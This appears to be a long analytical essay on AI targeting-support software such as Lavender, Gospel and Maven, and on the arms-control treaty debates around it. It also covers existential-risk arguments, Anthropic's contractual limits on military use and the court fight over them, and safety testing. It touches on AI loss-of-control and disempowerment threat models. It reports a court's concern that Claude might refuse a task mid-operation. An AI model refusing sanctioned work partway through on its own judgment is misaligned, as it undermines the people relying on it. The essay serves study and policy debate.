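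Such a right would rest on human rights law, which applies to AI throughout its life cycle, in peace and in war, according to Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). But Israel has long disputed that its human rights treaties bind it in Gaza, and intelligence agencies intercept much of their data without asking any company. This rule is the hardest of Article 36's to verify, because people in Gaza can't find out whether a program used their calls, and an inspector would need access to an intelligence agency's archives. A ban on scoring an entire population for targeting might protect more people. It would also be easier to police, since such a program needs a database that covers nearly everyone, and many engineers and officers would know about it.

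The third requirement is traceability and transparency. Traceability means that someone can later reconstruct how a target got onto a list, including the data, the score, the threshold and the person who approved it. Transparency means that states disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what harm these have caused. Such records would settle most of the factual disputes about Lavender in Gaza, including how long officers spent on each name and how many of the 37,000 the army attacked. Outsiders can easily check whether a state has published a report, but checking whether it is complete is much harder. Airwars could compare its own counts of civilian deaths with those an army admits, but it couldn't tell which strikes began with software.

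Armies will object that publishing the traits that raise a score would teach militants to avoid them. That is a good reason to keep the traits secret, but an army could still publish its error rate, the number of nominations it refused and the number it attacked. Israel publicised Gospel when it wanted to show how fast it could produce targets.

Article 36 answers the humanitarian argument for these systems by saying that benefits armies imagine in hypothetical scenarios should not outweigh the harm civilians have experienced in real wars, where armies have attacked more targets with "scant human evaluation". Reports from Gaza support this, but evidence from Ukraine's front line, where operators can see the target for themselves, does not. The proposed halt would also apply to Ukraine, whose government is very unlikely to accept it while Russia keeps using similar tools. A rule limited to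 software that proposes people as targets would lose less support, but it would not have protected the pupils in Minab if software did propose their school.

The joint statement that Amnesty published appeals to suppliers, who can act without a consensus in Geneva. Its signatories want companies to refuse contracts with armies that commit "possible violations of international law", which could describe almost any army at war. Israeli intelligence appears to have developed Lavender itself, so refusing to sell targeting software would not have stopped it. Withdrawing data storage and computing power might have had more effect, and the signatories say that Microsoft, Google, Palantir and others may have helped provide them. But companies can lose control of a product once they have signed a contract. Google and Amazon reportedly suspended their usual terms of service in contracts with the Israeli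 government.

### The machine that fires and the machine that chooses

Critics think the campaign has focused on the wrong technology for a decade. In *Red Herring, Meaningful Human Control and the Autonomous Weapons Systems Debate*, a March 2024 article on an Oxford University blog, the Israeli international law professor Yuval Shany argued that the debate about autonomous weapons "might be somewhat of a red herring". He pointed out that only one alleged case of an autonomous weapon in operational use was known at the time, while armies were already using software such as Gospel on a large scale, with many deaths. Yet diplomats and campaigners gave most of their attention to "killer robots".

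Meaningful human control is central to Shany's argument. Armies buy targeting software because it handles more data, faster, than people can, which also means that people cannot follow what it does in real time. The person in the loop may therefore be only a formality. Campaigners thus demand human control over weapons that armies rarely used in 2024, while armies lacked that control over systems they used every day. Shany would base the law on how armies use a machine rather than on how autonomous it is. He suggests assessing a system's impact before and after use, restricting it in some military situations, and setting out a clear chain of legal responsibility.

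Part of this is out of date. Autonomous weapons are no longer a distant threat, since Ukraine now reportedly launches drones that find Russian targets by themselves. Shany's example of GIS Arta also gives his argument little support, because the system gives artillery batteries targets that somebody has already found and does not choose whom to kill. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton's remark that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones, and infers that military AI will become harder to control as it improves. That may turn out to be true of language models that plan attacks, but Lavender is a classifier and has no such intelligence. If officers lost control of it, that was because the army gave them 20 seconds and no evidence, both of which it could have changed with an order.

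Shany is more persuasive when he says that the categories are merging. In August 2024, Mei Ching Liu, a researcher at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, gave the example of Fire Weaver, which the Israeli company Rafael developed with Israel's defence ministry. It collects information from sensors, distributes targets to weapons and selects the most suitable weapon within seconds. The army has implied that people stay in the loop, but Liu thinks the design lets the system attack by itself. Armies usually separate the staff who check whether a target is lawful from the operators who fire, and she argues that Fire Weaver removes this separation. A treaty on autonomous weapons might cover Fire Weaver as part of a weapon system but would still exclude Lavender, even if the army used both against the same man.

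A red herring is a distraction, so the critics also need to show that attention to one problem reduced attention to the other. The timing gives them some support, since states agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013 but held their first UN meeting on military AI in general in June 2026. It is doubtful that the campaign caused the delay, because governments set the agenda, and those that depend on targeting software had little reason to include it. The campaign's name may have done more damage than its choice of treaty, because people who hear about "killer robots" will expect a robot to do the killing, and an army that uses targeting software can truthfully say that a pilot dropped every bomb.

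### Why the campaign keeps its treaty narrow

Stop Killer Robots gives mainly practical reasons for concentrating on autonomous weapons. In its August 2026 briefing, the campaign said that 130 countries supported binding rules and that more than 70 were ready to negotiate from the existing text. With so much already agreed, it thought one year of negotiations would be enough. Adding targeting software would reopen definitions that delegates had spent years on and drive away states that depend on the software.

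In its annual report, Stop Killer Robots describes its wider work as a way of "building momentum and pressure" on the treaty talks. This explains why the campaign can call for a moratorium on AI targeting in June and leave it out of its treaty demands in August. The campaign therefore values work on targeting software partly for its effect on the treaty, even though the treaty excludes that software.

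Another reason comes from Human Rights Watch, which argues that it is a mistake to treat AI as a single weapon to define and regulate. On that view, drones and databases need separate rules. Shany's own argument also supports the campaign's approach. He says that states rarely give up a military advantage, and that extending strict limits to targeting software is unlikely to be feasible because armies already depend on it. If so, the campaign is right to start with weapons that fewer armies rely on, though this reason weakens as armies use more drones in Ukraine.

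The campaign also has a way around states that block consensus. Any member of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN secretary-general must then ask the other members for their views. If a majority agrees, currently at least 65 members, a negotiating conference open to every state follows. But the governments that object most could stay away. Israel, the United States and Russia all opposed binding rules in November 2026, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

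The narrow approach has not yet produced the strong rules that were supposed to justify it. The campaign complained in August that the Geneva text did not address weapons that target people. In a statement to the expert group that January, Human Rights Watch objected that drafters had removed a requirement for the effects of autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Article 36 wants targeting software to be traceable, but the draft no longer required this even of weapons that attack without any approval. The November conference then postponed the decision on binding rules for up to two years, which the campaign's director, Nicole van Rooijen, said "puts civilians and humanity at risk", A News reported. That result weakens the best argument for leaving out targeting software, which was feasibility.

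### Military AI at the REAIM summits and the United Nations

Governments discuss targeting software elsewhere, in talks on all military uses of AI. The Netherlands and South Korea started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. The first, in The Hague in 2023, ended with a Call to Action, and the second, in Seoul in 2024, with a Blueprint for Action. Neither contains binding rules or recommends new ones. Before the third summit, in A Coruña, Stop Killer Robots predicted more "unenforceable guidelines". Four months after that summit, Human Rights Watch wrote that the REAIM documents and similar declarations had raised awareness but were limited to abstract language about responsibility. It fears that such language obscures states' existing duties.

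The same two governments proposed a resolution on military AI at the United Nations. In 2024 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved it by 165 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia against, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The secretary-general published his first report on the subject in 2025, and the committee approved a second resolution that autumn by 163 votes to 5. The United States switched from yes to no and called the path the resolution might lead to "unwelcome and unhelpful", according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

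The resolutions won large majorities easily because they commit states to very little. The 2025 text urges states to "pursue national, regional, subregional and global efforts" on the opportunities and challenges of military AI, as quoted in Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Its only concrete step was a meeting in Geneva, held from 15 to 17 June 2026.

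Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes that meeting as the first of its kind under UN auspices. Participants discussed Maven's role in the strikes on Iran, and many warned that faster decisions leave less time for informed judgement. The options ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure, and the United States did not attend. Participants reached no consensus on any option but largely agreed that more consultations would be useful. South Korea suggested that states use the following months to prepare proposals for the General Assembly.

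India's ambassador told the meeting that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", according to NDTV. Few governments would disagree. An army that used Lavender as the officers described would also agree, since it could name the officer who approved each strike. Article 36 complains that international discussions have so far offered a "broadly permissive framework" for military AI. A binding rule would have to specify how much an approving officer must know and how much time he must have to decide. In June the governments did not get as far as debating a text.

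## How existential-risk advocates treat AI targeting support

Campaigners against killer robots were slow to address targeting software, and several critics say that people who fear extinction from AI have ignored it entirely. These critics also say that the existential-risk community's arguments cannot describe the danger of software like Lavender, because they concern a machine that escapes its users' control, while Lavender may have done what its users wanted. Anyone can check the charge of neglect against what the community has published and campaigned for, but the criticism of its arguments would still apply even if every member had condemned Lavender.

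### The critics' case

Bhatti's *AI Is Already Being Used to Kill Palestinians in Gaza* appeared in the American left-wing magazine In These Times within weeks of the first reports on Lavender. Bhatti complained that technology leaders who had warned of an existential threat in 2023 were "notably silent" on AI that already kills, and he urged readers to answer such warnings by saying that AI is already an existential threat. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the power of technology companies, likewise calls the AI safety debate "silent on arguably the most high-stake risks".

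Jacobin's *Israel's War Crimes in Gaza Show the Real Danger of AI* makes the complaint about ideas most plainly. It contrasts a science-fiction takeover by machines with people using AI to commit atrocities that are "100% man-made". It is unclear why wholly man-made atrocities would show a danger of AI in particular, as the title claims, unless the software let people kill more than they otherwise would have.

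*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, criticises longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today. It does not discuss military targeting. To illustrate the reasoning they object to, suppose a grant has one chance in a million of preventing extinction, and a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. The expected benefit is a million lives, many times the reported death toll in Gaza. Müller and Spielkamp argue that such a probability is a guess that looks like a measurement, and that the method gives almost no weight to rights and dignity because nobody can multiply them by a trillion. They conclude that work on present harms and work on extinction cannot simply complement each other, because "one framework is designed to override the other".

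The argument for prioritising extinction risk does not depend on longtermism. About eight billion people are alive now, so a 1 per cent chance of extinction this century would mean 80 million expected deaths without counting anyone unborn, although the 1 per cent is a guess. But this arithmetic is about where to put the next grant. A statement on Lavender takes almost no money or effort, so a belief that extinction matters more does not explain why somebody would decline to make one.

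### Military AI in the community's own work

Some existential-risk advocates have worked on military AI for more than a decade. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, and thousands of AI researchers signed it. In 2017 the institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which palm-sized drones hunt down politicians and students. In 2023 it released another, about a war that begins after armies build AI into nuclear command.

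The 2015 letter has the same gap as the Geneva definitions. It covers armed quadcopters that search for people who fit set criteria, but not remotely piloted drones for which people make all the targeting decisions. The letter's proposed ban did not cover Lavender, because officers approved the names it listed and pilots dropped the bombs.

In a 2023 book chapter, catastrophic-risk researchers Matthijs Maas, Kayla Lucero-Matteucci and Di Cooke asked how military AI could contribute to a global catastrophe, a subject they acknowledged their field had paid limited attention to. They doubted that swarms of autonomous weapons could soon kill on a catastrophic scale, since cost and production limits made them a poor substitute for existing weapons of mass destruction. They worried much more about AI in and around nuclear forces, and described six ways it could make nuclear escalation more likely.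 This comes close to decision support, because an officer who accepts a false missile warning from software shows the same automation bias as one who accepts a false target.

Lavender places very low in such a ranking because researchers in the field often set the threshold for a global catastrophe at around ten million deaths, more than four times the population of Gaza. This threshold leads them to study nuclear command and drone swarms and to pass over software that nominates individual people as targets. They can fairly be criticized for that, but Bhatti is wrong if he means that people who fear extinction ignore military AI.

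Bhatti complained mainly about company heads, and some of their companies have done worse than stay silent. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Military turn from major AI labs threatens race to the bottom* reports that Google removed a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. It also lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among companies that dropped earlier objections to military work. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, announced Google's change with a colleague in February 2025, though he had signed both the 2015 letter and the 2023 statement on extinction. His fear of extinction is hard to blame for the change, because Amazon and Palantir sell to armies without making such warnings. The wish for military contracts is a simpler explanation.

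### What AI safety policy leaves out

Governments that took up the language of AI safety also left out military use. In November 2023 Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its four discussions of risk covered misuse of advanced models, unpredictable leaps in their abilities, loss of control, and effects on society. The summit's declaration does not mention military use. In *The Era of AI-Generated War Crimes*, an article for the foreign-policy site Inkstick, Megivern wrote that ten countries and the European Union met again in Seoul in May 2024, seven weeks after the reports on Lavender, and again did not address it. She argued that AI safety efforts would be ineffective if they left out armies. She proposed writing meaningful human control into international law and extending the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement on arms exports, to more military uses of AI.

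After the Bletchley summit, several governments set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. Their international network excludes military AI from its remit, according to Blueprint for Free Speech. The institutes look for threats to the state, such as whether a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and don't examine what the state itself does. Lavender would have been outside their work anyway, because it is a classifier that an army built for one purpose. Claude, the language model inside the Pentagon's Maven system, is the kind of model they test, but testing whether it would help a terrorist does not measure how often it would mistake a school for a barracks.

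The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The act forbids police to predict from profiling alone whether a person will commit a crime, though they may use software to support an assessment already based on verifiable facts. The act does not stop a European army from using the same kind of score to propose the same person for killing.

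Warnings about extinction did not cause the EU AI Act's exemption for military systems, which was already in the European Commission's first draft in April 2021, two years before the extinction statement. Legislators justified the final version on the grounds that national security belongs to the member states and that international law is the better framework for the use of lethal force. Governments also had a separate forum for military AI, the REAIM summit, which first met nine months before the Bletchley summit. But REAIM has not produced binding rules, so its existence is not a good defence of leaving military AI out of other forums.

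Existential-risk advocates are harder to defend on the safety summits, because their worries shaped most of the agenda and they could have insisted that it include states' own weapons. Governments would probably have refused, as they do in Geneva, and China, which attended Bletchley, might have stayed away from a summit that covered weapons. Leaving armies out may have been sensible diplomacy, but it defined "safety" in a way that excluded the people armies attack.

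### Whether extinction talk drew attention from present harms

During 2023, many critics claimed that existential-risk advocates drew other people's attention away from present harms, which is a different charge from neglecting those harms themselves. The critics seldom offered data. An analysis from the end of that year looked for evidence in new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants, and a comparison with environmentalism. Its author worked in AI governance and acknowledged being closer to the side worried about extinction. The analysis covered present harms in general, such as biased algorithms, and the people who campaign about them.

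There was little sign in policy that talk of extinction had diverted attention from AI's other harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which followed months of publicity about extinction, also covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs. It left military systems to a separate memorandum. Critics of biased software were gaining Twitter followers at least as fast as before, and their funding did not fall. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against discriminatory software, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $0.57 million over five years in 2021.

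For Google searches, the analysis used a statistical model in which interest in a topic depends on interest in extinction risk and in AI generally. Changes were measured in standard deviations, which reflect how much searches for a topic usually vary. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright tended to fall by 0.3 and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League tended to rise by 0.3. For most topics, including "lethal autonomous weapons", the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The estimated effect for autonomous weapons was 0.1, with a plausible range from −0.16 to 0.30. Yet average interest in autonomous weapons was half a standard deviation lower after the spring of 2023 than in the months before, the largest drop among the 14 topics in the table. The model's results do not tie that drop to extinction talk, but the drop makes autonomous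 weapons the least reassuring case.

The author admitted that something else could drive both kinds of search, which would make the model wrong, and called each strand of evidence weak by itself. Twitter followers measure fame rather than influence, and foundations can take longer than a few months to change their priorities. The analysis did not measure interest in targeting software, which is its main weakness as evidence on that subject. Almost all of the data predate the first investigation of Gospel, in November 2023. A direct test would compare what safety organisations, their funders and journalists published about targeting software with what they published about other military technology, before and after extinction became a popular subject.

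The author concluded that the question was unimportant, because people would stop arguing about distraction if they agreed on how large each risk was. That may be true of disputes over biased algorithms, but it does not help much with Gaza, where nobody has to estimate the probability that strikes on nominated targets will kill civilians. People disagree about how much the software contributed and whose job it is to object.

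### When the software does what its users want

The main argument for extinction risk concerns a highly capable system that pursues its own goals and resists correction. Lavender has no goals, and an officer could change its list by moving a threshold.

The field's technical vocabulary also fits targeting support poorly. In 2018, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, defined an aligned system as one that tries to do what its operator wants. He meant this as one part of making AI safe, since an obedient system can serve a bad operator. By that definition, a more advanced Lavender would be aligned if it found exactly the people its commanders wanted to kill. It would also be aligned if it correctly estimated that fifteen relatives were in the house and reported that this was within the limit.

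Existential-risk advocates reply that they worry about misuse as well as loss of control. Most of their examples of misuse involve terrorists and criminals, though. The usual remedies are restricting access to dangerous models, screening customers, and letting governments test the models. These remedies depend on trusting the state, but in Gaza the user was a state, and its own engineers apparently built the software.

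Alignment research helps explain how Lavender flagged the wrong people. Engineers often cannot tell a program exactly what they want, so they give it a measurable substitute, and the program follows that measure even when it doesn't match their goal. Lavender's designers wanted to find members of Hamas's military wing, but the program looked for people with similar data and reportedly flagged police officers and civil defence workers. This explains the wrong names, but not the army's reported decisions to accept one wrong name in ten and to allow 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a correctly identified junior militant, which people made knowing what they were accepting.

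### Anthropic's two refusals

In 2026 Anthropic, a company that grew out of these worries, had to state publicly which military uses it would refuse. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 with the safety of advanced AI as their stated purpose, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the extinction statement. American defence and intelligence agencies have used its model, Claude, since 2024.

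In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, defined the weapons he meant as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". He wrote that they might be critical to national defence but that today's models were not reliable enough to power them, and he offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable.

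Amodei did not mention target recommendation in either of his public statements. He listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the uses Anthropic supported. A week later, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company's only concerns were the two exceptions, and that these did not touch "operational decision-making". These statements clearly imply that Anthropic allowed Claude to propose targets as long as a person approved them. When the second statement appeared, the war with Iran was five days old and the press was already reporting Claude's part in Maven. Amodei offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost so that troops would not lose them during major combat operations.

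In a brief that supported neither side, four rights groups objected to where Anthropic had drawn the line. They argued that human approval at such speed is little more than a rubber stamp on a tool that Anthropic itself considers unfit to decide who dies, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026). The groups also claimed that Claude was already helping the Pentagon to commit war crimes in Iran, although the public knows little about its part in the strikes. Their argument about reliability is much stronger than that claim. Anthropic said in its complaint, which Common Dreams quotes, that it had never tested Claude for the two uses it refused. A model that makes too many mistakes to choose targets alone makes the same mistakes when it chooses them for an officer, who may not catch them.

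Anthropic can defend its line on practical grounds. A ban on weapons without a human in the loop is easier to write into a contract than a requirement for adequate review. Anthropic also could not have checked whether review was adequate because, according to the district court, its limits on military use were purely contractual and it had no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude. Amodei adds that armies, not companies, should make military decisions. That is a good reason for a company not to veto particular strikes, but a weaker reason for it to supply target recommendations whose error rate nobody has published.

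Amodei warned that AI can combine scattered and individually harmless data into a full picture of any person's life, "automatically and at massive scale". This is a fair description of what Lavender reportedly did to the residents of Gaza. Anthropic refused to supply this method for surveillance of Americans, but its restriction doesn't protect anyone else, and Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

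OpenAI has since published its own limits. Its July 2026 principles rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The last limit could be broader than any in Anthropic's contract, since a decision to kill is high-stakes. But OpenAI describes its role as helping to inform such decisions, "not make them alone". That wording would still allow its software to produce a target list that an officer approves in seconds.

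The dispute moved to the courts after President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply chain risk. In August the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different statute. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this statute does not require the government to show a bad motive. Unlike the California judge, the appeals court majority emphasised that Anthropic builds restrictions into the model, and thought the Pentagon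 could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse a task mid-operation.

The Pentagon may therefore continue removing Claude, but on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would grant the request. The judges have considered free speech, fair procedure and procurement law, but not whether software should nominate targets, because Anthropic and the Pentagon did not disagree about that.

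### Arms races, concentrated power and fading judgement

Some existential-risk advocates make arguments that could connect their worries to targeting software, including one about arms races. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety argued in 2023 that armies will hand more decisions to AI because they fear that their rivals will, until a war can escalate faster than people can stop it. This fits Ukraine quite well. Russian jamming led Ukraine to put guidance modules on its drones, both armies now use similar technology, and some drones find targets without a pilot. Each step made sense to the army that took it, but together they have reduced the role of people in attacks.

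The arms-race argument fits Gaza badly. Hamas had no comparable software, and Israel sped up its targeting because it had run short of targets, not to keep pace with an enemy. The argument fits American policy better, but only in part. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which is the attitude Hendrycks and colleagues feared. But Iran was not ahead of the United States in automating targeting when the United States attacked it.

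A second argument is that AI concentrates power. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. In 2025 Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research group Forethought argued that AI could let a small group seize a state without them. The American exercises with Maven suggest that targeting software reduces the number of people an army needs. In Gaza, software let the Israeli army score almost the entire population, who had no say in it. But Israel already had overwhelming military power there, and its government did not use Lavender to seize its own state. Ukraine is close to a counterexample, since volunteers wrote much of its early software and it uses that software to hold off a larger country.

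Amodei's version of this argument does not cover people in Gaza or Minab. In a January 2026 essay, which the district court quotes, he called for a hard line against "AI abuses within democracies" and warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". His concern was what governments might do to their own citizens.

A third argument, about the erosion of human judgement, most closely matches the reports from Gaza. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a "gradual disempowerment" in which people rely on AI for more and more decisions until they can no longer influence the outcome, without any machine rebelling. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name and checks only that it belongs to a man still has the authority to refuse, but has lost most of the ability to use it. The comparison is weaker higher up the chain of command, because Kulveit and colleagues fear that society as a whole will be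 unable to take its decisions back, whereas the Israeli army could have restored the older checks with a single order. On Ukraine's front line, operators can still judge a tank for themselves, so the argument applies there mainly to drones that search an area on their own.

These connections give the existential-risk community reasons to care about targeting software, but only because of what it might lead to, such as a nuclear war, a coup or a helpless society. Someone who accepted all three arguments might still see no problem with a well-run version of Lavender in an army that no rival was racing and whose officers paid attention, though most critics would object to it.

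### Testing targeting software as safety-critical equipment

The AI Now Institute proposes holding targeting software to the kind of safety standards engineers use for aircraft controls and nuclear reactors, whose failures can kill people. In those fields, a developer must state a system's purpose, operating conditions and failure rate, then provide evidence that independent assessors can check. The institute argues that AI companies instead test their models on general tasks and make claims about military use that those tests cannot support. It adds that armies must first make current systems dependable, because future autonomous weapons will probably build on them. It wants a moratorium on military AI until someone can show that this is possible.

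*Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025), by an engineer and a lawyer, proposes legal safeguards at each stage of a system's life. Planners would identify the legal duties at the start. Designers would make the software explainable, keep records and reject models whose reasoning nobody can examine. Developers would test the software for legal compliance as well as technical performance, and operators would learn how it works and what they are responsible for. Reviews would continue after the army starts using the system, because software and its uses change. The paper's example is Maven, which operators turned from video analysis to targeting by experimenting with it. Approval for video analysis would not show that the system was lawful for targeting.

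Suppose an army had to make such a case for Lavender. It might claim that in Gaza this month, at a threshold of 80, no more than 2 per cent of the names are civilians. Assessors could support that claim with 95 per cent confidence by checking about 150 names at random and finding no mistakes. To support a limit of one in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 names without a mistake. The reported check of several hundred names found one in ten wrong, so the claim would have failed. The army would also have had to repeat the test whenever it lowered the threshold, and again after most of the population had moved. Requirements like these would have caught several of the reported faults.

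Targeting errors are harder for assessors to detect than aeroplane crashes, because an army often cannot tell whether a man on its list was a militant. If assessors check names against the same intercepts that the software used, they may repeat its mistakes and record them as successes. They would need separate evidence, such as captured membership records or investigations after strikes.

Choosing the pass mark for a test is a harder problem, and engineering does not settle it. An army that set an error limit of 15 per cent could have used the same sample of several hundred names to show that Lavender met it. Aircraft regulators can set strict limits because airlines, passengers and governments all want aeroplanes to land safely. People on a target list have no say in the limit for targeting software, and the army that sets it may want more targets.

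Testing does even less to prevent deaths that do not result from errors. Suppose the army carries out 1,000 strikes on homes and each kills ten relatives, a figure that one officer described to +972 Magazine as typical. If one name in ten is wrong, 100 of the targeted men are not militants. Perfect software would remove those 100 men, but if the army replaced them with 100 real militants and bombed them at home too, 10,000 relatives would still die. Engineers could improve the estimate of how many people are in each house, but Assaad and Dorsey doubt that engineers can build a proportionality judgement into the software at all.

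Assaad and Dorsey concede that Lavender and Gospel could, in principle, pass a formal legal review, because the problem was less their design than how the army used them. They want reviews to cover the manner of use too, including its speed and the number of targets. The lawyers conducting such a review would have to decide whether an army may bomb a junior militant at home with his family, and they would be supplied by commanders who had already decided that it may.
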